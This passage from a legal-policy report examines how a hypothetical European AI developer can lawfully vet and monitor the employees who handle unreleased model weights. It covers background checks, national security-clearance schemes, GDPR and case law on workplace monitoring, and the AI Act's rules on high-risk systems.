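| Germany | Allowed | Conditional: tell the candidate | Conditional: relevant offences, and the legal basis is disputed | Conditional: posts of trust | Conditional: specific reason |
| France | Allowed | Conditional: tell the candidate first | Conditional: exceptional, view only | Barred | Conditional: tell the candidate first |
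| Ireland | Allowed | Conditional: tell the candidate | Conditional: section 55, unspent only | Barred | Conditional: tell the candidate |
| Netherlands | Allowed | Conditional: tell the candidate | Conditional: certificate of conduct | Barred | Conditional: tell the candidate |
| Spain | Allowed | Conditional: tell the candidate | Barred | Barred | Conditional: job-related facts |
| Italy | Allowed | Conditional: professional facts | Conditional: law or collective agreement | Barred | Conditional: professional facts |
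| Poland | Allowed | Conditional: consent | Barred | Barred | Conditional: consent |
| Finland | Allowed | Conditional: consent | Barred | Conditional: listed posts of trust | Conditional: consent |
| United Kingdom | Allowed | Conditional: tell the candidate | Conditional: basic check | Conditional: relevant to the post | Conditional: tell the candidate |
| Switzerland | Allowed | Conditional: consent | Conditional: relevant to the post | Conditional: relevant to the post | Conditional: job-related facts |

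Each label simplifies a body of case law, and the answer can depend on the job. Employers hiring in other countries could start with Bird & Bird's *Background Checks*, which announces a guide to 21 jurisdictions with traffic-light ratings by role.

### Marta, Hugo and Aoife

Velmont can run its identity, qualification and employment checks on all three candidates, and ask each of them about outside interests and ties to governments, but it must prepare differently for each. Marta's questionnaire must refer to the duties of her post. Hugo must receive a description of every method and source before Velmont uses it. Aoife needs only the ordinary privacy notice. It would be simplest to give all three the fuller notice required in France, since telling people more than the minimum is lawful everywhere.

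Velmont should not ask any of them about convictions. In Munich the legal basis is too uncertain, and in Paris the permitted check is too limited to justify the trouble. The case for asking is stronger in Dublin, where section 55 might support a narrow question to Aoife. Although a false answer would give Velmont grounds to dismiss her later, Velmont could seldom discover the lie, and the two-person rule on exports already reduces the same risk in all three offices.

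The three offices must also keep their files for different periods. A rejected applicant in Germany normally has two months to raise a discrimination claim and three more to sue, so many employers delete applications after about six months. In Ireland the limit for bringing a claim is six months, which the Workplace Relations Commission can extend to 12. In France it is five years from the day the employer filled the post, and CNIL's *Référentiel durées de conservation gestion des ressources humaines* (2026) accepts that employers may keep a rejected candidate's file that long as evidence. Velmont would be holding Marta's data for years without a reason if it applied the French period in Munich, and might have no records left to answer a claim from Hugo if it applied the German period in Paris. The Paris office can reduce the intrusion by moving the file to a restricted archive and keeping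 only what explains its decision.

Velmont may sometimes also want to keep a record of a rejected candidate in case he applies again. If the man who appears for Hugo's interview turns out to be using someone else's passport, for example, he might try again in Dublin. The CNIL handbook allows lists of excluded candidates, but it expects employers to restrict them to fairly serious grounds, set the criteria in advance and inform the people concerned. Employers must also carry out an impact assessment. An entry that accuses someone of fraud may count as criminal-offence data, so Velmont should record only that the document and the person did not match. If the name reappears, someone should review the case again, since the new applicant might be the passport's real owner.

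### Whether one European standard is possible

Employers can't use the strictest national check everywhere, because a check that is routine in London may be illegal in Madrid. Even countries that allow the same check can require incompatible procedures, so a single European procedure could break the law in some of them. The law firm Sorainen compares the three Baltic states, all of which now allow some criminal record checks on the basis of legitimate interests. In Estonia, the employer must query the register itself, at €4 per query, and may not ask the candidate for the record. In Lithuania, the employer must get the record from the candidate and may not request it from the authorities. In Latvia, too, the candidate supplies the record when the employer relies on legitimate interests.

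Under Lithuanian rules in force since July 2024, an employer must publish a list of the posts that require a clean criminal record and the offences that disqualify someone from each. Applicants can then see in advance what would rule them out, and a manager can't invent a new disqualification after reading someone's file. Velmont could do the same for the checks it does run, by publishing which posts require a declaration of outside interests and what kind of interest would prevent access to the weights.

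A company can use a common standard if it includes only what is lawful in every country where it hires. Velmont's would cover the in-person identity check, required qualifications, job dates, and the declarations about conflicts of interest and links to governments. If it opened an office in Warsaw, it would have to collect some of the declarations after hiring. Velmont can also standardise the order of the steps, the chance to respond to a bad finding, and the rule that nobody gets access until the checks are complete.

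The main security objection to varying checks by country is that a hostile intelligence service will apply through whichever office checks least. This is a good reason to make the identity check equally strict everywhere, because an impostor could otherwise avoid Munich and apply to an office that hires by video call. It is a weaker argument for adding criminal record checks wherever they are legal, since those would not stop a spy with a clean record. Access controls are a better way to protect the three offices equally, because they don't vary with the engineer's nationality or place of work.

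Each of Velmont's offices should also keep its own vetting files under local rules and share only the result with the team that grants access. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 because his employer had passed more of his data to its parent company than the works agreement allowed, as CMS's *EuGH* reports. The court found that the transfer was unnecessary and that losing control of the data was itself a harm. The sum is small, but a central vetting database would contain data on everyone who had applied for access, so many people could bring similar claims.

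## Using state security vetting and laws that authorise it

Velmont can ask Marta whether she works for a foreign government, but the only lawful way to check her answer against police or intelligence files is state security vetting. A statute lets a public authority search its files on a person and tell the employer the result, usually without sharing the files. The statute also provides the authorisation that Article 10 GDPR requires for data on convictions. Legislators designed most of these schemes to protect government secrets, power stations and airports, so an AI developer first has to find out whether it may apply for vetting.

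| National scheme | Who asks for the check | Can an AI developer use it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Finland: Security Clearance Act | The employer | Yes, if the security service approves the post |
| France: restricted zones | The head of the organisation with the zone | Possibly, if a ministry creates a zone on its premises |
| Germany: Security Clearance Act | The employer, through a federal ministry | Only for classified government work or in a listed type of facility |
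| Netherlands: knowledge-security screening | Universities and research institutes, under the 2025 bill | No, the bill has not become law |

The table leaves out Ireland, whose police vetting does not cover guarding model weights.

### Finland

Finland's *Security Clearance Act* (2014, Ministry of Justice translation) best fits a company like Velmont. Section 22 covers people with access to an employer's trade secrets or technological development work, if misuse would cause the company significant economic harm. The company or its sector must also be a possible target of industrial espionage, or the vetting must be necessary to protect particularly important private economic interests. An engineer who works with unreleased weights should meet these conditions. The act defines a company as one that must appear in the Finnish business register, so Velmont would need a Finnish branch or subsidiary.

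Suppose Velmont opened one in Helsinki and wanted to give Aino access to the weights:

1. Velmont restricts access to the weights and secures its premises and systems. The act makes this a condition of vetting, so a company cannot vet people instead of limiting their access.
2. It asks the Finnish Security and Intelligence Service to approve the post. The service must first consult a board that includes ministries, trade unions and businesses.
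3. It announces the vetting in the job advertisement, and Aino consents in writing after learning what it involves.
4. The service searches the registers and interviews her if necessary.
5. It reports anything relevant to the post, and Velmont decides whether to hire her.

Private companies can request only concise and standard clearances, according to the law firm Fondia. A concise clearance draws on criminal records, fines, pending prosecutions and police files. A standard one also draws on credit and debt registers, foreign criminal records and the security service's own files. But for a post like Aino's, the service may examine foreign ties in depth only if she consents and something it has already found makes this necessary. A clearance could therefore miss the foreign connections that worry an AI developer most.

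Finland's Ministry of the Interior tells applicants, in *Applying for a job at the Ministry of the Interior*, to expect the checks to take four to seven weeks. A clearance lasts up to five years, during which the service can compare its register with police and court data and tell the employer about a suspected offence that would have changed the result. Most of the insiders in the British study turned against their employers after joining, so these later checks make the clearance more useful than a single check at hiring, though they would still miss an engineer whom the police have no reason to suspect.

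Aino can see the report, except for information from files that she has no right to inspect, and she can comment on what came up in the interview. The report does not bind Velmont and must not contain an official judgement of her reliability, so if Velmont turns her down, she has to challenge Velmont's decision under employment or discrimination law. Velmont must destroy the report within six months. Some posts require a formal certificate, and an authority that refuses one must give written reasons. Finnish administrative law generally allows a court appeal against the refusal.

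### Germany

The German Security Clearance Act protects classified state information and, separately, certain facilities against sabotage by their own staff. The sabotage rules cover sensitive posts in types of facility listed in a government regulation, mainly those whose disruption would endanger many lives, cause serious public alarm or weaken the country's defence. These criteria fit a power grid better than a company whose model might be stolen, and a commercial AI developer has no obvious place on the list.

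Velmont therefore cannot have Marta vetted merely because she works with model weights. If the German armed forces commissioned a model from Velmont and classified it, the staff who worked on it would need clearance. The federal economics ministry would run the vetting with the domestic intelligence service, but only for those staff.

The *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Sicherheitsüberprüfungsgesetzes und zur Änderung beamtenrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, reformed the act with effect from 16 January 2026. It made the checks deeper but did not extend them to AI developers. The authorities may now search all publicly accessible internet platforms, including social networks, as far as necessary, and applicants must list their own websites and social media usernames. After making their security declaration, applicants must also report contacts with foreign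 intelligence services, insolvency proceedings and criminal investigations as they arise. A private employer would struggle to justify most of these checks and reporting duties under the GDPR.

The reform also requires operators of listed facilities to report their sensitive posts within a year and bars them from filling those posts until the ministry has notified them of the vetting result. An operator can be fined up to €50,000 for failing to report a post and up to €10,000 for knowingly letting an unvetted or rejected person continue working there. The law allows exceptions for urgent work and for assignments of up to eight weeks, provided a vetted colleague accompanies the person throughout.

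Before the authority finds that someone is a security risk, it must normally let them respond in person to the relevant facts. It can set conditions on the person's work instead of rejecting them. Someone who is rejected can challenge the decision in an administrative court, but the courts leave the authority some room for judgement, and the protection of confidential sources may limit what the person learns.

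### France

French law protects sensitive research through restricted zones (*zones à régime restrictif*), which a ministry can create in public institutions or private companies. The zones are meant to prevent the theft of knowledge that could damage the economy, strengthen foreign armed forces, aid terrorism or contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Some computer-science laboratories already work in such zones, so an AI developer would not be excluded because of its subject matter.

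The ministry could vet Hugo if it agreed to create a zone in Velmont's Paris office. Velmont would send his identity details, career history and planned work to the ministry, whose security officials consult the relevant services. Velmont could let him work in the zone only after the ministry gave a favourable opinion. The procedure applies to both French and foreign applicants and often takes around two months. Hugo could ask an administrative court to annul a refusal, but the ministry may withhold reasons that involve national security.

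Entering a restricted zone without permission is a criminal offence. The regime applies to marked-out premises, so Velmont should allow access to the weights only from workstations inside the zone. Its Paris researchers could then no longer work on the weights from home, and visitors would need permission too.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government has spent several years trying to create a vetting scheme for research in sensitive fields, including AI. Its 2025 bill covered universities and research institutes, according to Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*, so it would not have made vetting available to a company like Velmont. Pascoe's *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* (2026) reports that the plan would have meant screening 8,000 foreign students and researchers a year.

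In June 2026 the education minister told parliament that this broad screening was not feasible. Her letter, the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), explains why:

- The bill did not define precisely enough where screening was necessary, which could have led to far more checks than planned.
- Few people have the technical and security expertise to decide which research is sensitive, and they work in many different organisations.
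- Institutions would have had to publish their decisions on which departments required screening, and so reveal where their sensitive work was.
- Vetting university researchers achieves little if their partners in companies can reach the same technology unvetted.

The coalition had wanted to screen only researchers from outside the EU, but the government concluded that this was not legally defensible. It is now studying a narrower scheme, which might cover fewer fields and exclude master's students. The minister hopes to report on its feasibility in spring 2027, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). She also wants companies and universities to face equivalent rules, so a later law could apply to AI developers.

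A separate Dutch law already provides for intelligence-service vetting in "positions of trust", including some in private companies. But ministers designate those positions, and an employer cannot obtain vetting just by asking.

### Two EU rules on background checks

Article 14 of the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022) requires Member States to set conditions under which operators of essential services may request background checks. The checks cover people in sensitive roles, people with access to premises or control systems, and candidates for either kind of post. Each check must at least confirm identity and search criminal records for offences relevant to the post. It must be proportionate and serve only to assess a security risk to the operator.

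Article 14 does not apply to Velmont, though it would suit the company well. Member States choose critical entities from listed sectors such as energy, transport, health and water, and AI model development is not listed. The list includes digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres, but the directive exempts it from Article 14. Member States may go further in national law. Germany transposed the directive through an act in force since 17 March 2026, according to the Bundesministerium des Innern's draft *Verordnung zur Bestimmung kritischer Anlagen nach dem KRITIS-Dachgesetz*.

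Cloud and data-centre companies instead come under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which sets cybersecurity rules for certain digital businesses. They must decide which roles require a background check and, as far as feasible, carry it out before the person starts. They choose what the check covers, but must take account of applicable laws, the risks and the systems involved.

The regulation does not cover model development as such. Developers that also sell cloud computing, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, must apply it to that business, and some of the staff concerned may also have access to model weights. A company that offers its model online might also count as a cloud provider, because the EU definition can include software that customers use remotely. If the regulation covered Velmont, the company could argue more strongly from it than from Article 55 of the AI Act that it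 has a legal obligation to run ordinary checks, because the regulation expressly mentions background checks. The regulation would still not authorise criminal-record checks, since it specifies no offences or records and refers companies to other laws.

The regulation probably covers the firm that runs Velmont's data centre, even if it doesn't cover Velmont itself. Velmont can ask that firm which roles it vets. It can also use the contract to require the firm to confirm that technicians working near Velmont's servers have passed vetting, without collecting their files.

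### How aviation law does it

EU aviation security law is an example of a law that clearly authorises vetting. It requires background checks for people who carry out security screening or access control, and for anyone with unescorted access to the restricted areas of an airport. The check covers identity, criminal records in every country of residence over at least the past five years, and work, education and any gaps in them over the same period. For the most sensitive posts, the authorities also consider relevant intelligence. The rules require regular repeat checks or continuous review.

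Member States then fit these posts into their own vetting systems. In Finland, for example, people with unescorted access to a restricted area need a standard clearance. Some cargo and supply workers outside those areas need only a concise one.

An airport worker can tell from these rules whether she will be checked and what the check will cover, but Marta has to guess both from the Code's phrase "might reasonably obtain" access. Aviation law also sets how intrusive the check is, so the employer does not have to decide.

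### Should governments vet AI staff?

Gekker and colleagues want governments and AI companies to work together on vetting, because the companies face state threats that none of them can handle alone. Meanwhile, developers have built their own programmes. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community for roles monitoring risks among its staff. The company also warned investors that it expects people to keep applying under false identities. Former intelligence officers may be better at spotting a suspicious application, but they have no right to search their old employer's files for a private company.

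German businesses have asked for wider access to state vetting, though not specifically for AI. An industry proposal in the Lobbyregister (2026) would give operators a right to have staff vetted for security-relevant areas not on the current list. In *Strukturelle Weiterentwicklung des Geheim- und Sabotageschutzes* (2025), the corporate-security association VSW-Bundesverband asks for a trustworthiness check and an end to repeated vetting of the same person.

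The Dutch debate offers some support for involving the state. Bergshoeff (2026) writes in *Kennisveiligheid* that a RAND Europe report for the Dutch education ministry found that universities lack the knowledge to screen people on their own. An AI developer may have a larger security team, but it also lacks the knowledge to detect a forged career or a hidden government sponsor. State files could expose a known intelligence officer who would pass every check Velmont is allowed to run, but not someone whom no European service has noticed.

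Government vetting would also give the state influence over who works in AI. An official could block a researcher for political activity or criticism of the government, and the company might be afraid to object. The Finnish scheme limits this danger by leaving the decision to the employer, whereas a German operator may not use a rejected person in a listed post. But even where the employer decides, few security managers would overrule a warning from an intelligence service.

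Delay is a serious problem when researchers have several job offers. The digital-industry association Bitkom, in *Verteidigungsfähigkeit braucht praxistauglichen Geheimschutz* (2026), describes German procedures as often lengthy and hard to plan, especially for companies new to security work. Adding more posts would also cost money; a Bundestag committee report estimated that the extra work from the 2026 reform would cost the authorities up to €22.565 million a year. Velmont could reduce the effect of the delay by letting recruits start on openly available models, but this would not work for an administrator whose whole job is controlling access.

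Vetting could exclude foreign researchers even without a nationality rule. Under the German act, the authority ends the procedure if it cannot verify someone's recent past, and that person may not take up the sensitive post. This could happen to a researcher from a country whose authorities do not answer German enquiries, even if nobody has found anything against her. The Dutch science academy KNAW and the research funder NWO welcomed the plan for narrower screening but warned of discrimination and risks to academic freedom, Vox magazine reports.

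The hardest objection to answer is that the reasons for a vetting decision may be secret. An intelligence service may have to protect an informant, but a researcher cannot correct a mistaken identity if nobody tells her what is in the file. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a Member State that excludes someone on security grounds under EU free-movement law must tell them at least the essence of those grounds. A vetting law for AI staff should guarantee the same, and if disclosing even the essence would expose a source, a judge should be able to examine the file.

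With those protections, a narrow scheme for people who can copy or alter the most capable models is justified. An EU provision could read:

> A provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk may ask the competent national authority to vet anyone it intends to let read, change or copy the model's unreleased weights, or control such access. The provider shall first limit access to those who need it. The authority shall verify the person's identity, search criminal records only for the offences listed in the Annex, and consult police and intelligence files where national law permits. Within 30 days, it shall tell the provider only whether it objects. The decision shall be valid for at most five years. The authority shall not object solely because of the person's nationality or an unverifiable past. Before objecting, it shall disclose the essence of its reasons to the person and hear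 their response. The person may appeal to a court. The provider shall delete the authority's answer when the person's access ends.

The first sentence gives the authorisation that Article 10 GDPR requires and names the posts, and the other two contain the safeguards. The Annex would have to be short, perhaps limited to espionage, theft of trade secrets, computer crime, bribery and identity fraud. The text leaves intelligence files to national law because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each Member State. A national parliament could pass its own version without waiting for the EU, but Velmont could then get staff vetted in only one of its offices.

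## Monitoring staff who have access

Monitoring can reveal how staff use their access after passing every check. But it also records the daily work of honest staff, so Velmont has to justify each tool by what it records and how the company uses the results.

### Four levels of monitoring

Suppose Velmont has hired Marta and given her access to the weights. It could monitor her at four levels, listed from least to most intrusive.

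| Level | What it records | Example | In the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Who opened the weights, when and for which task | Marta loads a saved copy of the model at 10:40 | Not named |
| Copy alert | Attempts to move weights to a device the company does not manage | Marta tries to copy weights to a USB drive | Appendix 4.2, point 2 |
| Device-wide detection | Programs, files and connections on every device | Marta's laptop runs an unknown program that contacts a foreign server | Appendix 4.5, point 6 |
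| Behaviour analytics | A worker's usual pattern of system use, with a score for departures from it | Marta's score rises because she has been working at night | Not named |

The Code calls for a six-monthly access review, which would be hard to do properly without access logs. It offers no such support for behaviour analytics, because none of the measures in Appendix 4 depends on scoring individuals.

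The entry on device-wide detection calls for endpoint detection "and/or" intrusion detection on all networks and devices, so Velmont could choose to record much more on the servers that hold weights than on a salesperson's laptop. Many endpoint products can also log every website an employee visits or let an analyst open files remotely, but Velmont would have to justify these extra functions separately.

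### The tests in Bărbulescu

The leading European judgment on monitoring at work is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights delivered on 5 September 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries. In July 2007 the company accused him of private internet use, which its rules forbade. He said he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later, the company showed him a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

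In Bărbulescu v. Romania, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee's right to respect for his private life and correspondence when they upheld his dismissal. He knew that private use of company resources was banned, but the courts had not established whether he knew in advance that the company might monitor his messages, let alone read them. The Court's summary for the public, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), adds that employers may still monitor communications if there are adequate safeguards against abuse.

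The judgment binds states, so it would affect Velmont when an employee challenges monitoring in a national court. The Grand Chamber listed six factors for national courts to consider. It wrote them for messages and other communications, but they are a sensible test for all four levels.

Employers should normally tell employees in advance that they will be monitored and what kind of monitoring it will be. Velmont can put the notice about access logs on the form Marta uses to request access, and tell her exactly what triggers a copy alert. Device-wide software needs a longer explanation, especially if it records web addresses. Behaviour analytics is the hardest to explain because the software determines what counts as unusual, so nobody can tell Marta beforehand what will raise her score.

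Courts should also consider the extent of the monitoring, including whether it covers the content of communications or only their flow, whether it covers all of them, how long it lasts, where it applies and how many people see the results. Access logs and copy alerts cover a few systems and reveal almost no messages. Detection software runs all day on 600 people's devices and may reveal a visit to a clinic's website. Behaviour analytics combines such records into a picture of one person, so it can intrude more than any one of those records alone.

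An employer needs legitimate reasons to monitor staff, and stronger ones to read the content of their messages. The risk of theft is a strong reason to log access to the weights and detect copying, but a weak reason to monitor the 570 people who cannot reach them. To justify monitoring those people's laptops, Velmont should rely on the risk that an outsider hijacks one and uses it to get further into the network. That risk justifies scanning for malware but not reading messages. To justify behaviour analytics, Velmont would have to explain what kind of theft the analytics would catch that its other tools would miss.

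An employer should use the least intrusive method that achieves its aim. Velmont can detect a copied model from the size and destination of a transfer, without opening anyone's messages. Access logs have no obvious substitute, since Velmont could not trace a theft without knowing who had opened the weights. Device-wide software passes this test if Velmont turns off the functions it doesn't need. Behaviour analytics probably fails it unless Velmont has already tried fixed rules and limits on outgoing data.

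Courts should also look at the consequences for the employee and at whether the employer used the results for the purpose it declared. An employer that logs access to protect the weights would fail the second test if a manager used the log to show that Marta starts work late. A copy alert leads to a question about one transfer, and a malware alert usually leads to someone cleaning the laptop. The effects of a high risk score are less clear, because a manager who has seen it may pass Marta over for promotion without accusing her of anything.

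The last factor is safeguards. Above all, the employer must not be able to read the content of messages unless it has told employees in advance that it might. This safeguard matters little for logs and copy alerts, but for device-wide software Velmont should require a second person's approval before an analyst opens an employee's files. If Velmont scored Marta's behaviour, it would have to let her see and contest the score. At every level of monitoring, she must also be able to go to a court that can decide whether Velmont met these criteria.

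Under these tests, Velmont could easily defend access logs and copy alerts for the 30 staff. It could also defend a restricted form of device-wide detection, but it would probably lose a dispute over behaviour analytics.

### Regulators' guidance and fines

EU privacy regulators issued Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work in the same year as the judgment. *Employee monitoring* (Ravenscroft, Hickman and Goetz, 2017) treats the two together as a warning to employers to take great care, though neither makes monitoring unlawful in itself. The opinion gives more weight to preventing misuse than to detecting it, so Velmont should block a forbidden transfer rather than record it and discipline the sender.

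The opinion also discusses software that scans outgoing email for confidential data. Employees should know the rules the software applies, and it should warn them before a suspicious message is sent so that they can cancel it. Velmont's copy alerts could work the same way. An engineer who picked the wrong destination by mistake would see a warning and correct her choice, and nobody would need to open a file on her.

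CNIL's 2021 recommendation on logging advises organisations to keep logs for six months to a year in most cases. CNIL also regards using security logs to count people's working hours as a misuse of the data.

The best-known French fine for monitoring employees is the €32 million that the data protection regulator, CNIL, imposed on Amazon France Logistique on 27 December 2023. The company runs Amazon's French warehouses, where workers use handheld scanners that record the items they handle. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), three indicators were unlawful. One flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, another flagged scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes. CNIL also considered it excessive to keep all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough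 for planning and appraisal.

On 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, cut the fine to €15 million. It found that legitimate interests justified all three indicators, but upheld the finding on retention, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* sets out the court's reasons. The speed indicator was meant to find storage errors and did not force anyone to work faster. The inactivity indicator did not count pauses shorter than ten minutes, and the third indicator covered only the periods immediately before and after scheduled breaks. But Amazon could not show why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days.

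The ruling partly helps Velmont, since it accepts alerts about individuals if they respond to narrow, work-related events. It is less helpful on retention, because Velmont wants to keep its access log for a year and so needs better reasons than Amazon had for keeping data for a month. Velmont can cite the need to compare successive reviews and the chance that a theft comes to light months later. Neither reason would justify keeping a year's record of every program on Marta's laptop.

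The French regulator's fine against a property company was much smaller, but the case is closer to office work. It fined the company €40,000 on 19 December 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). Two cameras continuously recorded images and sound in work and rest areas. Software on employees' computers also logged when they had not touched the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* notes that the company used the software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 to track remote work.

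The software also counted time on websites that the company had labelled productive or unproductive, and regularly took screenshots. According to Hogan Lovells, CNIL considered this a breach of data minimisation. The Enforcement Tracker's list of articles includes Article 35 GDPR, on impact assessments. Velmont needs an impact assessment for its monitoring too. It should also turn off any screenshot function in its detection software, since a screenshot can capture a bank balance or a message to a trade union.

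Smaller cases are common. IAPP's *CNIL issues 10 consolidated penalties to public, private entities* reports ten sanctions totalling €97,000, after complaints about issues including the tracking of company vehicles during employees' breaks. Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) describes a company that hid cameras to detect theft but could not show that the system was temporary and proportionate.

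Employers can also break the rules without special software. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million because managers at its service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read the notes. A security team that recorded every rumour about the 30 staff could end up with a similar archive.

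### How often a flag is wrong

The following figures are invented. Suppose one of Velmont's 600 staff is a malicious insider, and that each year behaviour analytics flags 90% of malicious insiders and 2% of honest staff. Suppose also that malicious insiders are as common among the 30 people with access as among the rest.

| | Watching 600 | Watching 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insiders, on average | 1 | 0.05 |
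| True suspicions a year | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| False suspicions a year | About 12 | About 0.6 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 7% | 7% |

Monitoring only the 30 people cuts false suspicions from about 12 a year to about one every 20 months. But about 93% of those flagged would be innocent in either case. An honest engineer monitored this way for ten years would have an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

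Malicious insiders may be more common among the 30, because a foreign intelligence service would target those posts. If one in 60 of them were malicious, about 43% of the people flagged would be malicious, and most would still be innocent. The 2% false-alarm rate may also be too low for this group, because Velmont's on-call engineers log in at night and open whatever the fault requires. Normal behaviour is hard for software to learn when a job is full of emergencies, and 30 people in different roles provide little data.

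Fixed rules catch only the methods someone has thought of, so an insider who takes a little data at a time might never break one. Behaviour analytics wouldn't solve this problem, because the software would come to treat the gradual theft as normal. Strict limits on outgoing data are a better answer, since they can make such a theft take years.

A second warning sign makes a suspicion much more credible if it is independent of the first. In the original example, if the second sign had the same error rates as the first, about 77% of the people with both signs would be malicious. Working late and making a large download on the same night are not independent signs, because a deadline could explain both. A missing approval, or a destination that no project uses, would give Velmont stronger evidence.

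### Who decides after an alert

Article 22 GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suspension and dismissal clearly have such effects. Losing access for weeks probably does too, at least for an engineer whose job depends on it. The exceptions cover decisions that the law authorises, that are necessary for a contract, or that the person has explicitly consented to. None is a safe basis for acting against an employee because of an automated score that is usually wrong.

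Monitoring software can immediately block a single transfer for an hour, because this hardly affects the employee in the way that action against her personally would. Any such action should wait for a human decision.

After the SCHUFA judgment, adding a manager who routinely clicks "confirm" would not be enough. The reviewer needs the underlying log entries, time to ask Marta what happened, and the authority to reject the flag. With the invented figures, a competent reviewer would reject about 13 of every 14 flags. Velmont can therefore count how often its reviewers reject flags, and should be concerned if they almost never do.

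### When the AI Act applies to the software

Annex III, point 4 of the AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An ordinary access log is not an AI system, nor is an alert that only follows a rule written by a person. Detection software often uses machine learning, but mostly to analyse programs and network connections. If it also gives each employee a risk score, it is probably high-risk, like behaviour analytics.

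The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this category broadly. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) explains that monitoring is high-risk if it systematically evaluates workers, even when it does not directly affect their hours or pay. The Commission's draft also treats background-check systems that produce composite risk scores as high-risk, but not tools that only check whether a credential is genuine.

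The guidelines exclude monitoring required by external legal or regulatory obligations, such as transaction logging under market-abuse rules. Velmont would have a weak argument that its cybersecurity duty under Article 55 is such an obligation for behaviour analytics, because neither Article 55 nor the voluntary Code mentions them. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never if they profile people, for instance by automatically evaluating their reliability. Human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

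The European Commission published the drafts in May 2026 for feedback before adopting a final version (*Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026). Velmont should check the final text before relying on any of these details.

Employers' duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act will start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026. Article 26 will require an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The GDPR already requires employers to inform staff about monitoring.

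AI developers may want to build their own monitoring tools. If Velmont used one of its models to rate each engineer from the access logs, the company would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system as well as its user. It would then also be responsible for the system's risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment.

One of the AI Act's original prohibitions bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to a timeline from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not from the words of a message. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property from theft. Velmont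 therefore may not use AI with cameras or microphones to look for nervous or resentful engineers. Software that searched staff chat for resentment might fall outside the ban, but it would scan everyone's messages and be hard to justify under Bărbulescu.

Another prohibition covers AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Theft of trade secrets is a crime, so the ban could cover a tool that uses engineers' personality, debts and travel to rate them as likely thieves. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Commission's guidelines also leave companies some room to assess risks while protecting their business. An alert that weights have been sent to an unknown device is much safer legally, because it responds to an event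 rather than to someone's character. Breaching either prohibition can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### A design for the 30

Velmont should use access logs, copy alerts and restricted detection software, but not behaviour analytics. It should also give each of the 30 staff a separate workstation for the weights, with no email, chat or private browsing. It can then log activity on that machine closely without learning much about their private lives, and record far less on their ordinary laptops.

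| Record | What Velmont logs | Who reads it | How long Velmont keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | User or AI agent, time, task number, approver and files opened | Two security analysts; reviewers at the six-monthly check | 12 months |
| Copies and exports | Source, destination, size and approvals | The two analysts | 12 months |
| Weights workstations | Programs, attached devices and network connections | The two analysts | 90 days |
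| Ordinary devices of all 600 staff | Signs of malware or an attack, but no screenshots, keystrokes or message content | The security team | 30 days, or until it has dealt with an attack |
| Named reviews | The event, the employee's explanation and the decision | The two people who approved the review, and the employee | 30 days after an innocent explanation; otherwise until any proceedings end |

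The analysts should see a code instead of a name. Because there are only 30 people, the analysts will sometimes guess who it is, so the code mainly prevents casual browsing. Each entry must show whether an AI agent acted under an employee's login, or Marta may have to explain a transfer she did not make. Velmont can monitor agents much more closely than people, as long as the agents' records don't reveal too much about the employees they work for.

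The seven access administrators must not be able to change or delete the logs, because the logs also record the administrators' own activity. Each analyst needs a personal login, and the system should record what they look up. In the Amazon case, CNIL criticised a shared account for the video system because it made it harder to trace who had done what.

Only these events should open a named review:

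- an export of weights without both approvals
- an attempt to move weights to a device outside the registry
- outgoing data above the monthly limit
- an attempt to switch off logging or detection software
- access without a valid task number, if the user has not answered an automatic query within one working day.

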